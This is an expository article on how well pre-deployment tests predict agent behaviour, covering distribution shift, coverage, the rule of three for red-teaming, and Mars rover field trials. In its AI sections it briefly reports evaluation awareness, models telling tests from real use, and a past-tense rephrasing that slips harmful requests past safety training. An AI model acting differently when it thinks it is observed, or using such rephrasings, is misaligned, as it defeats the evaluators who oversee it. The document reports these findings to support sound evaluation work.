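# How well pre-deployment test environments predict an agent's behaviour in the field

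## What it means for a test to predict behaviour in the field

Pre-deployment testing means observing a system in a controlled setting before anyone relies on it. Space agencies drive rovers across deserts on Earth, roboticists run their machines in simulators, driverless-car companies stage difficult traffic situations, and AI developers give language models thousands of written prompts. These systems are all agents, meaning that they choose their own actions. The test environment is the setting where people observe an agent before deployment, such as a simulator, a desert or a set of prompts. The field is wherever the agent works after deployment, such as Mars, a warehouse, a city street or a conversation with a customer.

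People almost always run pre-deployment tests to learn how an agent will behave in the field. If an agent fails 2% of the time in a simulator, the tester has to infer from that how it will fail outside the simulator, and the inference can be wrong. How easily it goes wrong depends a good deal on what the tester wants to conclude.

### Ranking, rate and absence claims

A ranking claim is a prediction that one agent will do better than another in the field, which may be all someone needs to choose between two robots. A rate claim is a prediction of how often something will occur, such as a robot getting stuck on 4% of its drives. Anyone budgeting for repairs needs a rate claim. An absence claim is a prediction that something will not occur, or will occur less often than a stated limit. Most claims that a product is safe are absence claims.

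A test can rank agents correctly without predicting their failure rates accurately, and vice versa. For example, a simulator that is too harsh might double every failure rate. Two robots that fail 5% and 10% of the time in the field would then fail 10% and 20% of the time in the simulator, so their order would be right but both rates would be wrong. A convenient measure of how wrong a rate is is the multiplicative error, the larger of the predicted and observed rates divided by the smaller. It is 1 for a perfect forecast and 2 for this simulator. If another test gives two robots failure rates of 5.0% and 5.2%, and they fail 5.3% and 5.1% of the time in the field, both forecasts are very accurate (the worse one has an error of 1.06), but a buyer who relied on the ranking would choose the worse robot.

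Rankings of models are often thought to carry over to new data better than scores do, and in image recognition this is true. Models keep much the same order on many other datasets as they have on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as the computer scientist Moritz Hardt recounts in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, matching ImageNet in size but differing as much as possible in everything else. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the order was the same. Accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar datasets. Hardt also reports that rankings are less stable on language-model benchmarks that pool many different tasks into one ranking, where adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order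 of the leaders.

Those results compare one dataset with another, and performance at a working site can be harder to predict. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) follows AI systems that interpret sensor data in two mines over nearly three years. The usual laboratory test for such systems is a random split of the recordings into a larger training set and a smaller test set, so the same people and devices appear in both. In matched configurations, this test overstated performance in deployment by up to 0.41, and its ranking of the systems did not predict their ranking underground. For language-model agents, *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites an analysis of six benchmarks in which the rank correlation between benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. A ranking of agents may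 therefore transfer well or hardly at all even between benchmarks.

### Two robots on gravel and sand

A ranking can reverse even when every measurement behind it is correct. For example, two hypothetical delivery robots, A and B, have different strengths.

| Failure rate | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| On gravel | 2% | 8% |
| On sand | 20% | 10% |
| In a test with equal amounts of each | 11% | 9% |
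| At a site with 90% gravel and 10% sand | 3.8% | 8.2% |

Robot A fails 2% of its trials on gravel and 20% on the other terrain, while robot B fails 8% and 10%. The testers run half of their trials on each terrain, so A fails 11% of the time overall and B fails 9%, which makes B look better. But the customer's site is 90% gravel. There A fails 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8% of the time and B fails 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 8.2% of the time, more than twice as often. B is the better choice only on sites with less than 62.5% gravel. The test's estimate of the failure rate at the customer's site was nearly right for B (too high by a factor of 1.1) but too high by a factor of almost three for A, because A's performance varies much more between terrains.

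A difference between the mix of situations in the test and the mix in the field is a distribution shift. The repair in this case is reweighting. Keep the result for each terrain, discard the overall average, and take a new average in the field's proportions:

field failure rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Each w is one kind of situation's share of the field, and each f is the agent's failure rate in that kind of situation. The last line of the table is this sum. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends the same weighting for language-model benchmarks. For MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, it advises weighting each subject by its share of actual use, and also publishing results for the worst tenth of subjects because an average hides them.

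A robot C that failed 1% of the time on gravel and 9% on sand would beat both A and B on every mix of the two, because it would fail less often on each. Changing the mix can reverse a ranking only if the agents have different strengths. That may be part of why rankings have held up so well within image recognition, where a better model tends to be better at most kinds of picture, and why they are less reliable for benchmarks that combine unrelated tasks.

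Reweighting requires, among other things, that someone know the weights. A customer can survey a site to estimate them, but a chatbot's developer cannot survey next month's conversations. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that what users type depends on their own choices, the interface and the model's last reply, so past conversations alone do not determine the process that will produce future ones. A developer can always write down a probability distribution over inputs, but future inputs may not follow it. This is a fair objection to claiming certainty about the weights, but a weaker one to using recent traffic as a rough guide, because how well that works is an empirical question.

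The tester also needs to run enough trials in the situations that matter. If 190 trials were on gravel and 10 on sand, and the site turns out to be mostly sand, the reweighted figure depends almost entirely on those 10 trials.

The rate within each kind of situation must also stay the same. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026), which derives deployment-weighted scores for language models, explicitly assumes that the mix of situations may change but the distribution of results given a situation does not. The derivation also requires that the test can produce every kind of situation that occurs in deployment, a condition the robots' customer is about to violate.

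### Terrain that nobody tested

Suppose that 5% of the site is ice, and that the other 95% is gravel and sand in the same nine-to-one proportion as before. Nobody tested either robot on ice. The gravel and sand contribute 0.95 × 3.8 = 3.6 percentage points to A's failure rate. The ice adds nothing if A never fails on it and 5 points if A always does. A's failure rate at the site is therefore between about 3.6% and 8.6%, and the trials don't show where in that range it falls. The width of the range equals the share of ice, and more trials on gravel and sand would not narrow it. Reweighting the results would not help either, because there are none for ice. Econometricians call such a quantity partially identified, meaning that the data limit it to a range but do not determine its exact value.

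Coverage is the share of field situations that the test contains, here 95%. The missing 5%, on ice, affects some claims more than others. B's failure rate could be anywhere from 7.8% to 12.8%, which overlaps with A's range, but for B to come out ahead, A would have to fail on ice about 84 percentage points more often than B does. Unless there is reason to expect that, the ranking is fairly safe, but A's failure rate is uncertain by more than a factor of two. Absence claims are the least safe, because if the customer is mainly worried about slides that destroy the robot, all of those slides may happen on ice.

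Machine-learning researchers also distinguish a changed mix of situations from missing situations, usually when comparing training data with the data a model meets later. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with the kinds of shift that occur in practice. In subpopulation shift, every group in the later data also appears in the training data, but in a different proportion. In domain generalisation, the later data come from hospitals, cameras or families of molecules that were absent from the training data. Accuracy can differ widely between groups. One model that identified land use from satellite images was right 55.3% of the time for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa, so its overall accuracy depends heavily on the share of African images in the data. Koh and colleagues also point out that the distinction is less clear when a situation is present but very rare.

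Not every shift does harm. Koh and colleagues chose the ten datasets partly because performance dropped a lot on them, and they list others where it did not, including one on recognising objects from cars in different locations. A shift matters only to the extent that the agent's results differ between the situations that have become more common and those that have become rarer.

*Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023), a statistics paper about populations that a study could sample only in part, reviews the standard options, which also apply to a tester who has no data from ice. The tester can restrict the claim to the terrain tested, "on gravel and sand". The tester can drop terrain from the analysis, but this assumes that terrain makes no relevant difference, and robot A's figures of 2% and 20% are already evidence against that. Or the tester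 can extrapolate from a model, for example by fitting a physical model of wheel grip to gravel and sand and applying it to ice, in which case the accuracy of the prediction depends on the model.

Restricting the claim is the most honest of these, and driverless-car developers do it routinely. They define an operational design domain, which specifies the places, roads, weather and traffic in which a car is meant to drive. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that such conditions are part of the claim itself, so anyone who wants to extend the conclusion to new conditions needs new evidence. The drawback, which *Synthesis estimators* spells out, is that a restricted claim answers a smaller question. It doesn't help someone who has to decide about the ice, and a reader who applies it to the whole site tacitly assumes that ice is like the rest of the site.

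### Environments that respond wrongly and agents that notice the test

The calculations so far assume that each robot's measured failure rate on each terrain is accurate. But if the trials took place in a simulator, A's 20% is its failure rate on simulated sand. Suppose real sand gives way more easily and A fails on it 40% of the time. Then A's failure rate at the site without ice is 1.8 + 4.0 = 5.8%, but reweighting predicts 3.8% because it uses the simulated rate for sand.

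Fidelity is how closely the test environment's responses to actions match those of the real environment. It is separate from coverage. A simulator may include every terrain at the site but model each one slightly wrong, while an outdoor sandpit has real sand but no ice. Fidelity matters a great deal for agents because their actions affect what they face next, whereas it hardly matters for a program that labels photographs, since the labels do not change the photographs. If a robot's wheels slip, it has to choose its next move from a different place, and an odd reply from a chatbot changes what the user writes back. Small errors in the environment's responses can therefore accumulate over a long task.

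A test environment only needs to resemble the field in ways that affect the agent's behaviour. The colour of the sand makes no difference to a robot that steers by touch, and a crude simulator that models grip accurately may predict the robot's failures better than a visually realistic one that doesn't. Researchers often check a simulator's predictions directly by correlating several agents' scores in it with their scores on real hardware.

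Finally, a test can mislead if the agent behaves differently because it is being tested. Language models can sometimes recognise that a scenario is artificial, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Even if the test has the right mix of situations, omits nothing and responds realistically to the agent, the measured failure rate may then differ from the rate in the field.

In the sum above, a different mix of situations gives the failure rates the wrong weights, and missing situations leave out whole terms. Low fidelity and evaluation awareness make the failure rates themselves wrong. Running more trials makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce any of these errors.

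### What a clean record is worth

Sample size does matter for absence claims, and here there is a simple and exact piece of reasoning. Let p be the probability that an agent fails on any one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A larger p makes a clean record less likely. So ask how large p could be before the clean record becomes a one-in-twenty coincidence:

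(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and the upper limit on p, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the limit is 1%. A robot with a true failure rate of 1% would have only about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure.

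Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, presented the rule to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero. They credited it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. They examined well-known series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series included an injury to a major blood vessel that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limits on the risk still ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the series, and a limit of 12 in 100 corresponds to only about two dozen patients. The true risk may have been far lower, but two dozen operations without such an injury were too few to show it.

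Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to red-teaming, in which evaluators try to draw harmful outputs from a language model. For several harm rates, the table gives the number of clean trials needed and the chance that a model with that rate would produce no harmful outputs on a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

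| True harm rate | Clean trials needed at the 5% standard | Chance of a clean result on 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 94.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.5% |

Kaur uses these figures against people who dismiss safety benchmarks, and the first row supports the argument well. If the concern is a failure rate of one in a hundred, a few hundred trials without a failure are substantial evidence that a model's rate is lower. The argument is weaker for the bottom rows. A model that produces a catastrophic output once in 100,000 requests will almost always pass, so passing is almost no evidence against failures that rare. Comparing two models can take more prompts than putting an upper limit on one model's failure rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harm rates of 0.5% and 1%, a tester needs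 about 3,679 prompts for each model.

All of this assumes independent trials, but real trials often come in groups. Three hundred drives might consist of 25 runs down each of 12 slopes. The usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a group and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 300 drives are equivalent to about 88 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%. Kaur treats this substitution as only a rough guide; an exact limit requires a model of the dependence. Kaur also counts a hundred messages from an expert to a model as one trial if the expert chooses each message in light of the last reply.

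A rate claim can also depend on the unit counted. Kaur's example is the published documentation for Claude 2, a language model from the AI company Anthropic. It reports that 4 of 328 test prompts led to a response that evaluators judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the documentation does not give the number of responses judged more harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users because they receive individual responses.

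The rule of three also applies only to the kinds of situations in the sample. If a robot completes 300 drives without a failure on gravel and sand, mixed in the field's proportions, the upper limit on its failure rate on those surfaces is about 1%. If the remaining 5% of the site is ice, where every drive could fail, the limit for the whole site is about 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or 6%. When the share of untested situations has no known limit, neither does the failure rate, because the failures could all occur in situations that are common in the field but almost absent from the test. Kaur looked for such a mismatch by comparing two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of textual similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it seems, because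 the queries came from ordinary use and the test prompts are meant to look like attacks. Whether they look like real attacks is unknown, because there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

### The evaluation gap in general-purpose AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to guide, is the broadest recent assessment of general-purpose AI systems. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from pre-deployment tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in real use. They attribute this gap partly to the fact that many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are named for, for instance because a model can use a shortcut to find the right option in a multiple-choice question.

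Bengio and colleagues also describe a study in which developers had adjusted language models to sound warmer. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable originals, so a buyer comparing scores would have seen little difference. They note that people can use a general-purpose system for almost anything, so testers cannot foresee every use. Researchers found, for example, that putting a harmful request into the past tense could get it past a model's safety training. Bengio and colleagues also report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. They warn that a red team that finds no risks has not shown that the risks are low, because flaws often escape detection, particularly when the team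 has little access to the system or few resources.

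## What Mars rover rehearsals in Earth deserts test

Space agencies rehearse Mars rover missions at analog sites, which are places on Earth that resemble another planet in some respect, such as bare, stony deserts. Most rovers in these rehearsals choose only some of their own actions. A rover may find its own way around a boulder, but people usually decide which boulder to visit. The rehearsals therefore test the science team, its software and its daily routine as well as the rover.

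### How a campaign runs

In a blind campaign, the organisers take a rover to a site and keep its location secret from the scientists, who direct the rover from a distant control room. The scientists start with aerial or satellite images, like those they would have of a landing site, and after that they know only what the rover sends back. They study the data, agree on targets and send the rover a sequence of commands by satellite. The rover carries out the commands and returns new data, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle represents one sol, a Martian day.

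Because the site is on Earth, geologists can examine the rocks by hand, and surveyors may measure the rover's actual position. The organisers can use these findings as ground truth to check the control room's conclusions. Keeping the location secret from the control room protects this check, since a geologist there could otherwise look up the published geology.

### The FIDO trials

FIDO (Field Integrated Design and Operations) was a 75-kilogram prototype rover from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs NASA's Mars rover missions. JPL's *FIDO Rover* lists four field trials held before the twin Mars Exploration Rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, landed in January 2004. They were at Silver Lake in California (1999), Black Rock Summit in Nevada (2000), the Soda Mountains in California (2001) and Grey Mountain in Arizona (2002).

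The first was only partly a rehearsal, because the core team worked at Silver Lake and could watch the rover, although it ran some operations "over the horizon" for practice. According to Washington University's *Silver Lake Test Schedule*, surveyors recorded the rover's true positions to compare with those in its own data. A short return visit in October 1999 tested upgrades.

In the blind trial of May 2000, the team at JPL concluded over 18 simulated sols that the site contained dolomite-bearing rocks, basalt, and volcanic rock that had partly altered to the clay mineral kaolinite. *Remotely sensed geology from lander-based to orbital perspectives* (Jolliff, Knoll and colleagues, 2002) reports that an infrared spectrometer, which identifies minerals from reflected light, also let the team match these rocks to outcrops the rover could not reach. *FIDO science payload simulating the Athena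 Payload* (Haldemann, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2002) assesses the team's understanding of the site only qualitatively, as "appropriate".

Drilling is one of the few activities with a countable result. Haldemann and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if the drill touched the chosen rock and cut into it, even if it brought back no core. By that standard, the drill succeeded in three of five attempts in April 1999, two of three in October and one of six in the blind trial. The 95% confidence interval for one success in six runs from below 1% to 64%. Two months after the blind trial, Arvidson, Baumgartner and colleagues (2000) wrote in *FIDO Field Trials in Preparation for Mars Rover Exploration and Discovery* that the trials had already shown operations such as coring to be "tractable". The successes show that a rover can drill a rock on command, but mission planners also need to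 know how often an attempt will work, and so few attempts provide very little evidence of that.

The trials taught the organisers more about procedure. Scientists had to wait for large panoramas to load, so the pace depended on the software rather than on scientific judgement. The daily planning cycle also had to include time to convert raw infrared readings into usable spectra and interpret them. The team never used the panoramic camera's colour bands to identify minerals, because the processing took too much work. Haldemann and colleagues concluded that a camera with three ordinary visible colours might have been more useful for quick decisions. The team also got better results from the infrared spectrometer after learning that the instrument needed direct sunlight and worked best on bright rocks.

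Some of the difficulties came from the test itself. Field staff had to switch the spectrometer in and out of standby by hand, and the rover's data did not show whether they had done so. When a spectrum was poor, the scientists often suspected a missed switch, though the cause was cloud, poor light or a dark rock in all but one case. They would not have to consider a missed manual switch on Mars, so this small part of the set-up was unrealistic.

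### The ten-day rehearsal of August 2002

By 2002 the rehearsals had a narrower purpose. In JPL's *Rehearsal Readies Scientists for NASA's Next Mars Landing* (2002), the mission's science manager, John Callas, said the test was meant to teach scientists to do geology remotely "rather than to test the rover hardware". About fifty scientists directed the FIDO rover from JPL for ten days, simulating two Martian days (sols) in each.

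Backes, Norris and colleagues (2003) give the timetable in *The Science Activity Planner for the Mars Exploration Rover Mission*. For each sol, the team spent 15 minutes reviewing the previous commands and 45 minutes assessing new data. After a 15-minute science meeting and 15 minutes of preparation, groups responsible for soil, atmosphere, geology, mineralogy and long-term planning met for 45 minutes to combine their requests into one plan. A smaller team then took 90 minutes to review the plan, turn it into commands, check them and send them. The rover then worked for 90 minutes, after 225 minutes of planning.

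The organisers also maintained the information barrier by allowing only the engineers and the test director to talk to people in the field. A representative from NASA headquarters attended to decide matters such as whether the team had met its success criteria.

The trial also tested a planning tool. JPL had used an earlier version in the 2000 and 2001 trials and rebuilt it for the mission. Scientists could now mark a target in one image and see it in every other image of the same spot, drag activities from each group's plan into the shared one, and step through a simulation of what the rover would do. The tool also plotted how much time, energy and data capacity a plan would use, so people at the main meeting could reject a plan that needed more than the rover had.

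The team met all of its success criteria. FIDO drove 202 metres, dug two trenches with its wheels and took a full colour panorama. Backes and colleagues concluded that the tool would meet the mission's needs for science planning. That conclusion is reasonable for the steps up to and including the main meeting, because the users and tasks were close to the real ones. The rehearsal supports this conclusion less well for the later steps, because the mission was going to use different software for them.

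The distances FIDO drove in two desert trials, even averaged, would have been a poor forecast of how far it would drive per sol at a third site, let alone on Mars. It covered about 10 metres per sol in 2002, but only 30 metres in 18 sols, or 1.7 metres per sol, in the blind trial of 2000. *FIDO prototype Mars rover field trials, Black Rock Summit, Nevada* (Arvidson, Squyres and colleagues, 2002) attributes the short distance to the geology of the 2000 site, which was so rich that the team had little reason to move on. The sixfold difference between the two deserts was thus largely due to what there was to study at each.

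### What Spirit and Opportunity then did

A search found no published comparison between what the FIDO trials led people to expect and what Spirit and Opportunity did, although one may exist. Yingst, Cohen and colleagues (2011) come closest in *Testing Mars-inspired operational strategies for semi-autonomous rovers on the Moon*. They write that the mission's working methods came partly from field tests and partly from other simulations, and that these methods framed many decisions on Mars. After landing, scientists adapted the methods to unexpected circumstances and found more efficient ways to use the instruments.

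Yingst and colleagues' description of routine work on Mars allows a rough comparison with the FIDO reports. The basic sequence was the same on Mars as in Nevada: the team took panoramas, picked a place, approached it, photographed it more closely and only then put the arm's instruments on a few chosen spots. Time for analysis was also short in both places. Yingst and colleagues say that the scientists on the real mission spent much of their time running the rover instead of studying its data. The remark about colour has a parallel too, because the team on Mars often took pictures through just three filters to imitate ordinary colour, though it did so because data and power were limited.

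The rehearsals were too short to cover everything the mission did. When Spirit or Opportunity reached a feature of high scientific value, the team might study it for 25 to 40 sols, so a single stop could last longer than an entire FIDO trial. The environment, not scientific priorities, limited how long these stops lasted; Yingst and colleagues mention Spirit's work at a formation called Home Plate before the Martian winter.

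In 2002 JPL expected the rovers to operate for at least three months. SpaceNews reported in 2008 that they had spent four and a half years supplying data and lessons for later missions. Opportunity was still working around sol 1961, more than twenty times the expected minimum, when it examined a meteorite from all sides. The original prediction did not fail, because three months was a minimum rather than a forecast. But the rovers spent most of their operating time doing things no rehearsal had covered, on hardware older than any used in the trials.

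The comparison therefore supports using the trials to prepare for a way of working, but not to forecast performance. The published results are mostly distances and completed tasks, and they include no predicted rates that could be checked later.

### Rover methods against human geologists

Yingst and colleagues tested the methods used on Mars at the remains of a volcano in the New Mexico desert to see what those methods would miss. In their experiment, the GeoHeuristic Operational Strategies Test (GHOST), a field assistant carried the camera in place of a rover, so breakdowns and difficult ground could not affect the result.

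Two scientists at a base camp saw only the images the assistant brought them, which usually took about five minutes to arrive. They chose six stops from a panorama and followed the Mars routine at each. Two other geologists, the "Tiger Team", examined the same stops and several more by ordinary means, walking around boulders, picking up stones and using hand lenses. Both teams' findings were compared with published studies and a full survey by a local geologist.

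The scientists using rover methods identified the main rock layers and the main processes that had formed the part of the site they sampled, but they missed volcanic ash and fragments of glass. They also nearly missed the xenoliths, pieces of the Earth's mantle that lava had carried to the surface, although these lay all over the site and the Tiger Team noticed them at its first boulder. The image from the third stop showed some, but the scientists mistook them for mineral-filled bubbles in the lava and moved on to more urgent pictures. They looked again only after seeing the blocks at the sixth stop. They later realised that they had been sitting a metre from a xenolith 7 centimetres across, which they had to ignore because it was off the route.

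Time was part of the problem. The Tiger Team had finished with one boulder and left while the scientists were still taking a three-image view of it to choose a close-up target. The scientists twice reconsidered their list of stops but never changed it, whereas the Tiger Team abandoned the planned route almost at once.

The human geologists also made mistakes. They rejected the idea that a mound of sandstone had slid down from the cliffs, but later X-ray analysis supported it. They probably mistook calcite for gypsum, too. Because a ground-truth team can be wrong, a campaign is more informative if it has a third source of evidence to settle disagreements.

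Yingst and colleagues concluded that the Mars methods suit a first reconnaissance but probably not a search for one particular material, such as water ice on the Moon. The methods are much better at supporting claims that something is present than claims that it is absent, so a site may have plenty of xenoliths even if a rover team reports none. This evidence comes from only one full day at one site, with two geologists on each side, but a later experiment in Iceland had broadly consistent results. In that experiment, described in AAS Nova's *Identifying Rocks*, Yingst and other collaborators sent a human team and a simulated rover team to a 60-metre outcrop resembling the layered rocks that the Perseverance rover was exploring. The rover team could usually tell volcanic from sedimentary rock, but the human team was more accurate and more detailed, perhaps because it could follow layers sideways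 and view them from different distances.

### Zoë in the Atacama

People made every decision in GHOST, but Zoë, a solar-powered rover from Carnegie Mellon University, makes some of its own. It has worked mainly in Chile's Atacama Desert, the driest desert on Earth, where it had covered more than 300 kilometres at eight sites by 2019 (Spice, 2019, *CMU's Zoë Rover Shows Robots Can Find Subterranean Organisms*). In the first campaigns, from 2003 to 2005, the project's rover could travel up to 10 kilometres a day. Cabrol, Wettergreen and Warren-Rhodes (2007) report in *Life in the Atacama* that it detected microbes from the fluorescence of chlorophyll and of dyes, and could interpret its readings while moving and decide which targets to analyse further.

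In the 2013 campaign, Zoë drove 50 kilometres in two weeks and drilled 32 samples from depths of up to 80 centimetres. People then dug a pit beside each drill hole and took 61 samples of their own at 10-centimetre intervals. Warren-Rhodes, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Subsurface Microbial Habitats in an Extreme Desert Mars-Analog Environment*, analysed the DNA in both sets.

The two sets of samples broadly agreed. Bacterial communities changed with depth, and the rover's spectrometer identified minerals that laboratory instruments confirmed. But the layers were less distinct in the rover's samples. The drill dug 10 to 20 centimetres at a time, bringing up the loosened material before going deeper, and Warren-Rhodes and colleagues think that this mixed the sediment. The pits showed clearly that diversity fell with depth and that communities formed six groups tied to particular depths. A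 mission with only the drill would have located the microbes less precisely.

One site, an ancient dry lake bed, yielded no DNA at any depth. Perhaps nothing lived there, or salts in the sediment had blocked the extraction. To check, the researchers added known amounts of the bacterium *E. coli* to sediments that had yielded no DNA. They recovered 60 to 80% as much DNA as from a pure culture, so blocked extraction probably didn't explain the earlier results. This control is much stronger evidence that DNA was absent than repeated negative results would have been, because a blocked test would come out negative every time.

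Zoë only collected the sediment, and people analysed its DNA in a laboratory. The campaign showed that a rover can recover samples good enough for life detection. A later Atacama project did more of the detection in the field. *The Atacama Rover Astrobiology Drilling Studies (ARADS) Project* explains that the project's final test, in 2019, used a site new to the team, with a separate manual study as a control. The rover delivered drilled material to prototypes of flight instruments, and *A Mission Simulating the Search for Life on Mars* reports that these detected signs of life in samples from a basin but not in those from the surrounding desert.

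### A rover that chooses its own science targets

*Rover Science Autonomy in Planetary Exploration* (Noe Dobrea, Banks and colleagues, 2025) describes field tests in Arizona in 2021 and Utah in 2022 in which the rover Zoë made decisions a geologist would otherwise make. Zoë started with a map that gave each patch of ground a probability for each of six possible origins, such as deposition by water or alteration by hot fluids. After each measurement, the rover identified minerals, looked up which origins could produce them and updated the probabilities. It then drove to the place within 50 metres where the origin was most uncertain.

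The researchers compared this with the usual arrangement, in which scientists choose each stop. The same science team worked on both versions, so the researchers ran the human-directed one first and fixed the rover's starting map before that run began, to limit how far lessons from the first run could help the second. A geologist outside the science team surveyed the sites independently. The researchers' results for Yellow Cat Flat, the Utah site, include a third run in which the rover could search within 100 metres.

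| | Scientists chose stops | Rover chose, within 50 m | Rover chose, within 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of operation | 20.9 | 9.0 | 3.4 |
| Stops per hour | 0.5 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Kilometres per hour | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Spectra from the mast per hour | 12.4 | 42.9 | 92.7 |

The rover collected spectra about three and a half times as fast when it chose its own stops from the nearer area. The figures for the wider search were better still, but in that run the crew skipped several of the measurements that require contact with the ground. The rover was faster mainly because it did not have to wait for people to analyse data. That wait would be longer on Mars, where teams typically plan a sol at a time, so a rover that chooses its own stops should still be faster there. The ratio would probably be different, because it depends on how quickly this team worked in Utah.

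Faster data collection does not necessarily lead to better conclusions. Noe Dobrea and colleagues measured scientific yield by the rate of data collection, but they also report that the probabilities settled after 10 to 20 measurements and that further data did not change the final interpretation. For seven of the eight rock units with a final result, the rover's leading hypothesis was deposition in rivers, lakes or the sea. The independent geologist agreed that rivers and lakes had laid down the rocks, but also found evidence of later soil formation and mild metamorphism (change by heat or pressure). The rover's leading hypotheses omitted that later history, although its map still showed some probability of other origins. The human-directed team noted later alteration but described the original rocks only as "sedimentary".

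The rover made a more serious error in the first season. Its lookup table listed kaolinite as a product of hot fluids but left out soil processes, which can also produce it. The rover kept finding kaolinite and so kept favouring the wrong origin. More measurements could not correct this, because the rover interpreted each new detection using the same faulty entry. Noe Dobrea and colleagues think that one more round of review by the scientists would have exposed the mistake, and they recommend such reviews between command cycles. They also enlarged the table for the second season. Tests in this desert could expose wrong entries only for minerals found there, such as kaolinite.

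### The case for leaving the laboratory

The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) has tested robots in deserts in Utah and Morocco and on volcanic terrain in the Canary Islands. *Artificial Intelligence for Planetary Exploration* (2026), its review of a decade of these field tests, argues that they are a necessary step between the laboratory and another planet. Laboratory tests leave out much of what goes wrong in the field, and a test on another planet would be so complex that it would amount to the mission itself.

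The review's best example is a robot arm whose designers knew that uneven ground would tilt the robot and the objects it had to grasp. They believed that the arm's five joints, together with the robot's own movement, gave more than enough freedom to compensate. But in the usual grasping position, two joints turned the arm sideways and three moved it up and down, so none could correct for tilt. According to the review, this was obvious in hindsight, but nobody recognised it until the field tests. Those tests exposed the flaw without anyone planning to look for it, because the ground was already uneven. A sloping board in the laboratory might have exposed it too, but only if someone had thought to use one.

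Other surprises came from the ground. In Utah a hard crust covers softer material, as it does in places on Mars, and a wheel can break through and be hard to get out. In lava tubes, drops of solidified lava look like loose gravel but are fixed to the floor, where they can trap a wheel. If the controller keeps pushing, the robot may topple.

Most of the adjustable settings in the robots' software needed retuning at each new site, according to the review, and DFKI expects the same on a real mission, even after analog tests on Earth. This weakens the case for treating a successful field test as a forecast, because a good result in Morocco shows what the robot can do after engineers have adjusted it to conditions there. The review proposes that missions set aside time and energy for tuning after landing, or that researchers develop software with fewer settings or automatic tuning.

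### What no site on Earth supplies

Martian gravity is the most obvious omission from desert tests, and changing the prototype's mass only partly makes up for it. By JPL's figures, Spirit and Opportunity had about 2.5 times FIDO's mass. Because Martian gravity is 38% of Earth's, they weighed roughly as much on Mars as FIDO did in the desert. But sand also weighs less on Mars, and no change to the rover can reproduce that.

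Drilling raised a related problem. The designers of FIDO's drill expected a Mars rover to weigh less than 300 newtons on Mars, less than half of FIDO's weight on Earth. The drill could push with 150 newtons, and at least once it lifted and moved even FIDO. Spirit and Opportunity carried a tool for grinding rock surfaces instead of a coring drill, so the mission never tested what the trials had found about coring.

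Some instruments cannot work normally either. Air on Earth is too dense for the X-ray instrument that Spirit and Opportunity used to measure chemical elements, so FIDO went without one. Another instrument contained a radioactive source, so for safety the 1999 crew locked the rover and a chosen rock in a trailer and ran the measurement overnight. That tested the instrument but not the job of placing it on a rock outdoors. The depth at which Zoë's team found microbes in the Atacama is also a doubtful guide to how deep to drill on Mars, because water reaches the Atacama's sediment from fog and rain above, whereas on Mars it may rise from below.

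The terrain is also less unknown than it seems, because the organisers of a blind trial know the site even though the scientists do not. DFKI advises visiting candidate sites without the robots first to check that the experiments are feasible, and sometimes removing vegetation. Noe Dobrea and colleagues selected their sites partly for how easily the rover could drive across them. Such preparation is sensible when a campaign takes weeks of work, but it removes some of the places where a rover would fail. Mission planners also choose landing sites carefully, but they use only orbital data, and Curiosity's wheels were later damaged on a type of ground that its tests had not included.

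Finally, rehearsals differ from missions because people are nearby and the campaign is short. When Zoë broke down during a joint exercise with astronauts in Utah, a crew member stood in for it at some of the meeting points. GHOST's geologists knew they could always return to New Mexico, and Yingst and colleagues think this makes time pressure on Earth different from that on a real mission. Tests of self-driving software have the same limits. In March 2026 ERNEST, a JPL prototype used as a testbed for a possible lunar mission, covered about 16 miles of Californian desert in 37 hours of driving. Engineers followed behind it, according to NASA.

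## How Curiosity's wheels met terrain that the tests left out

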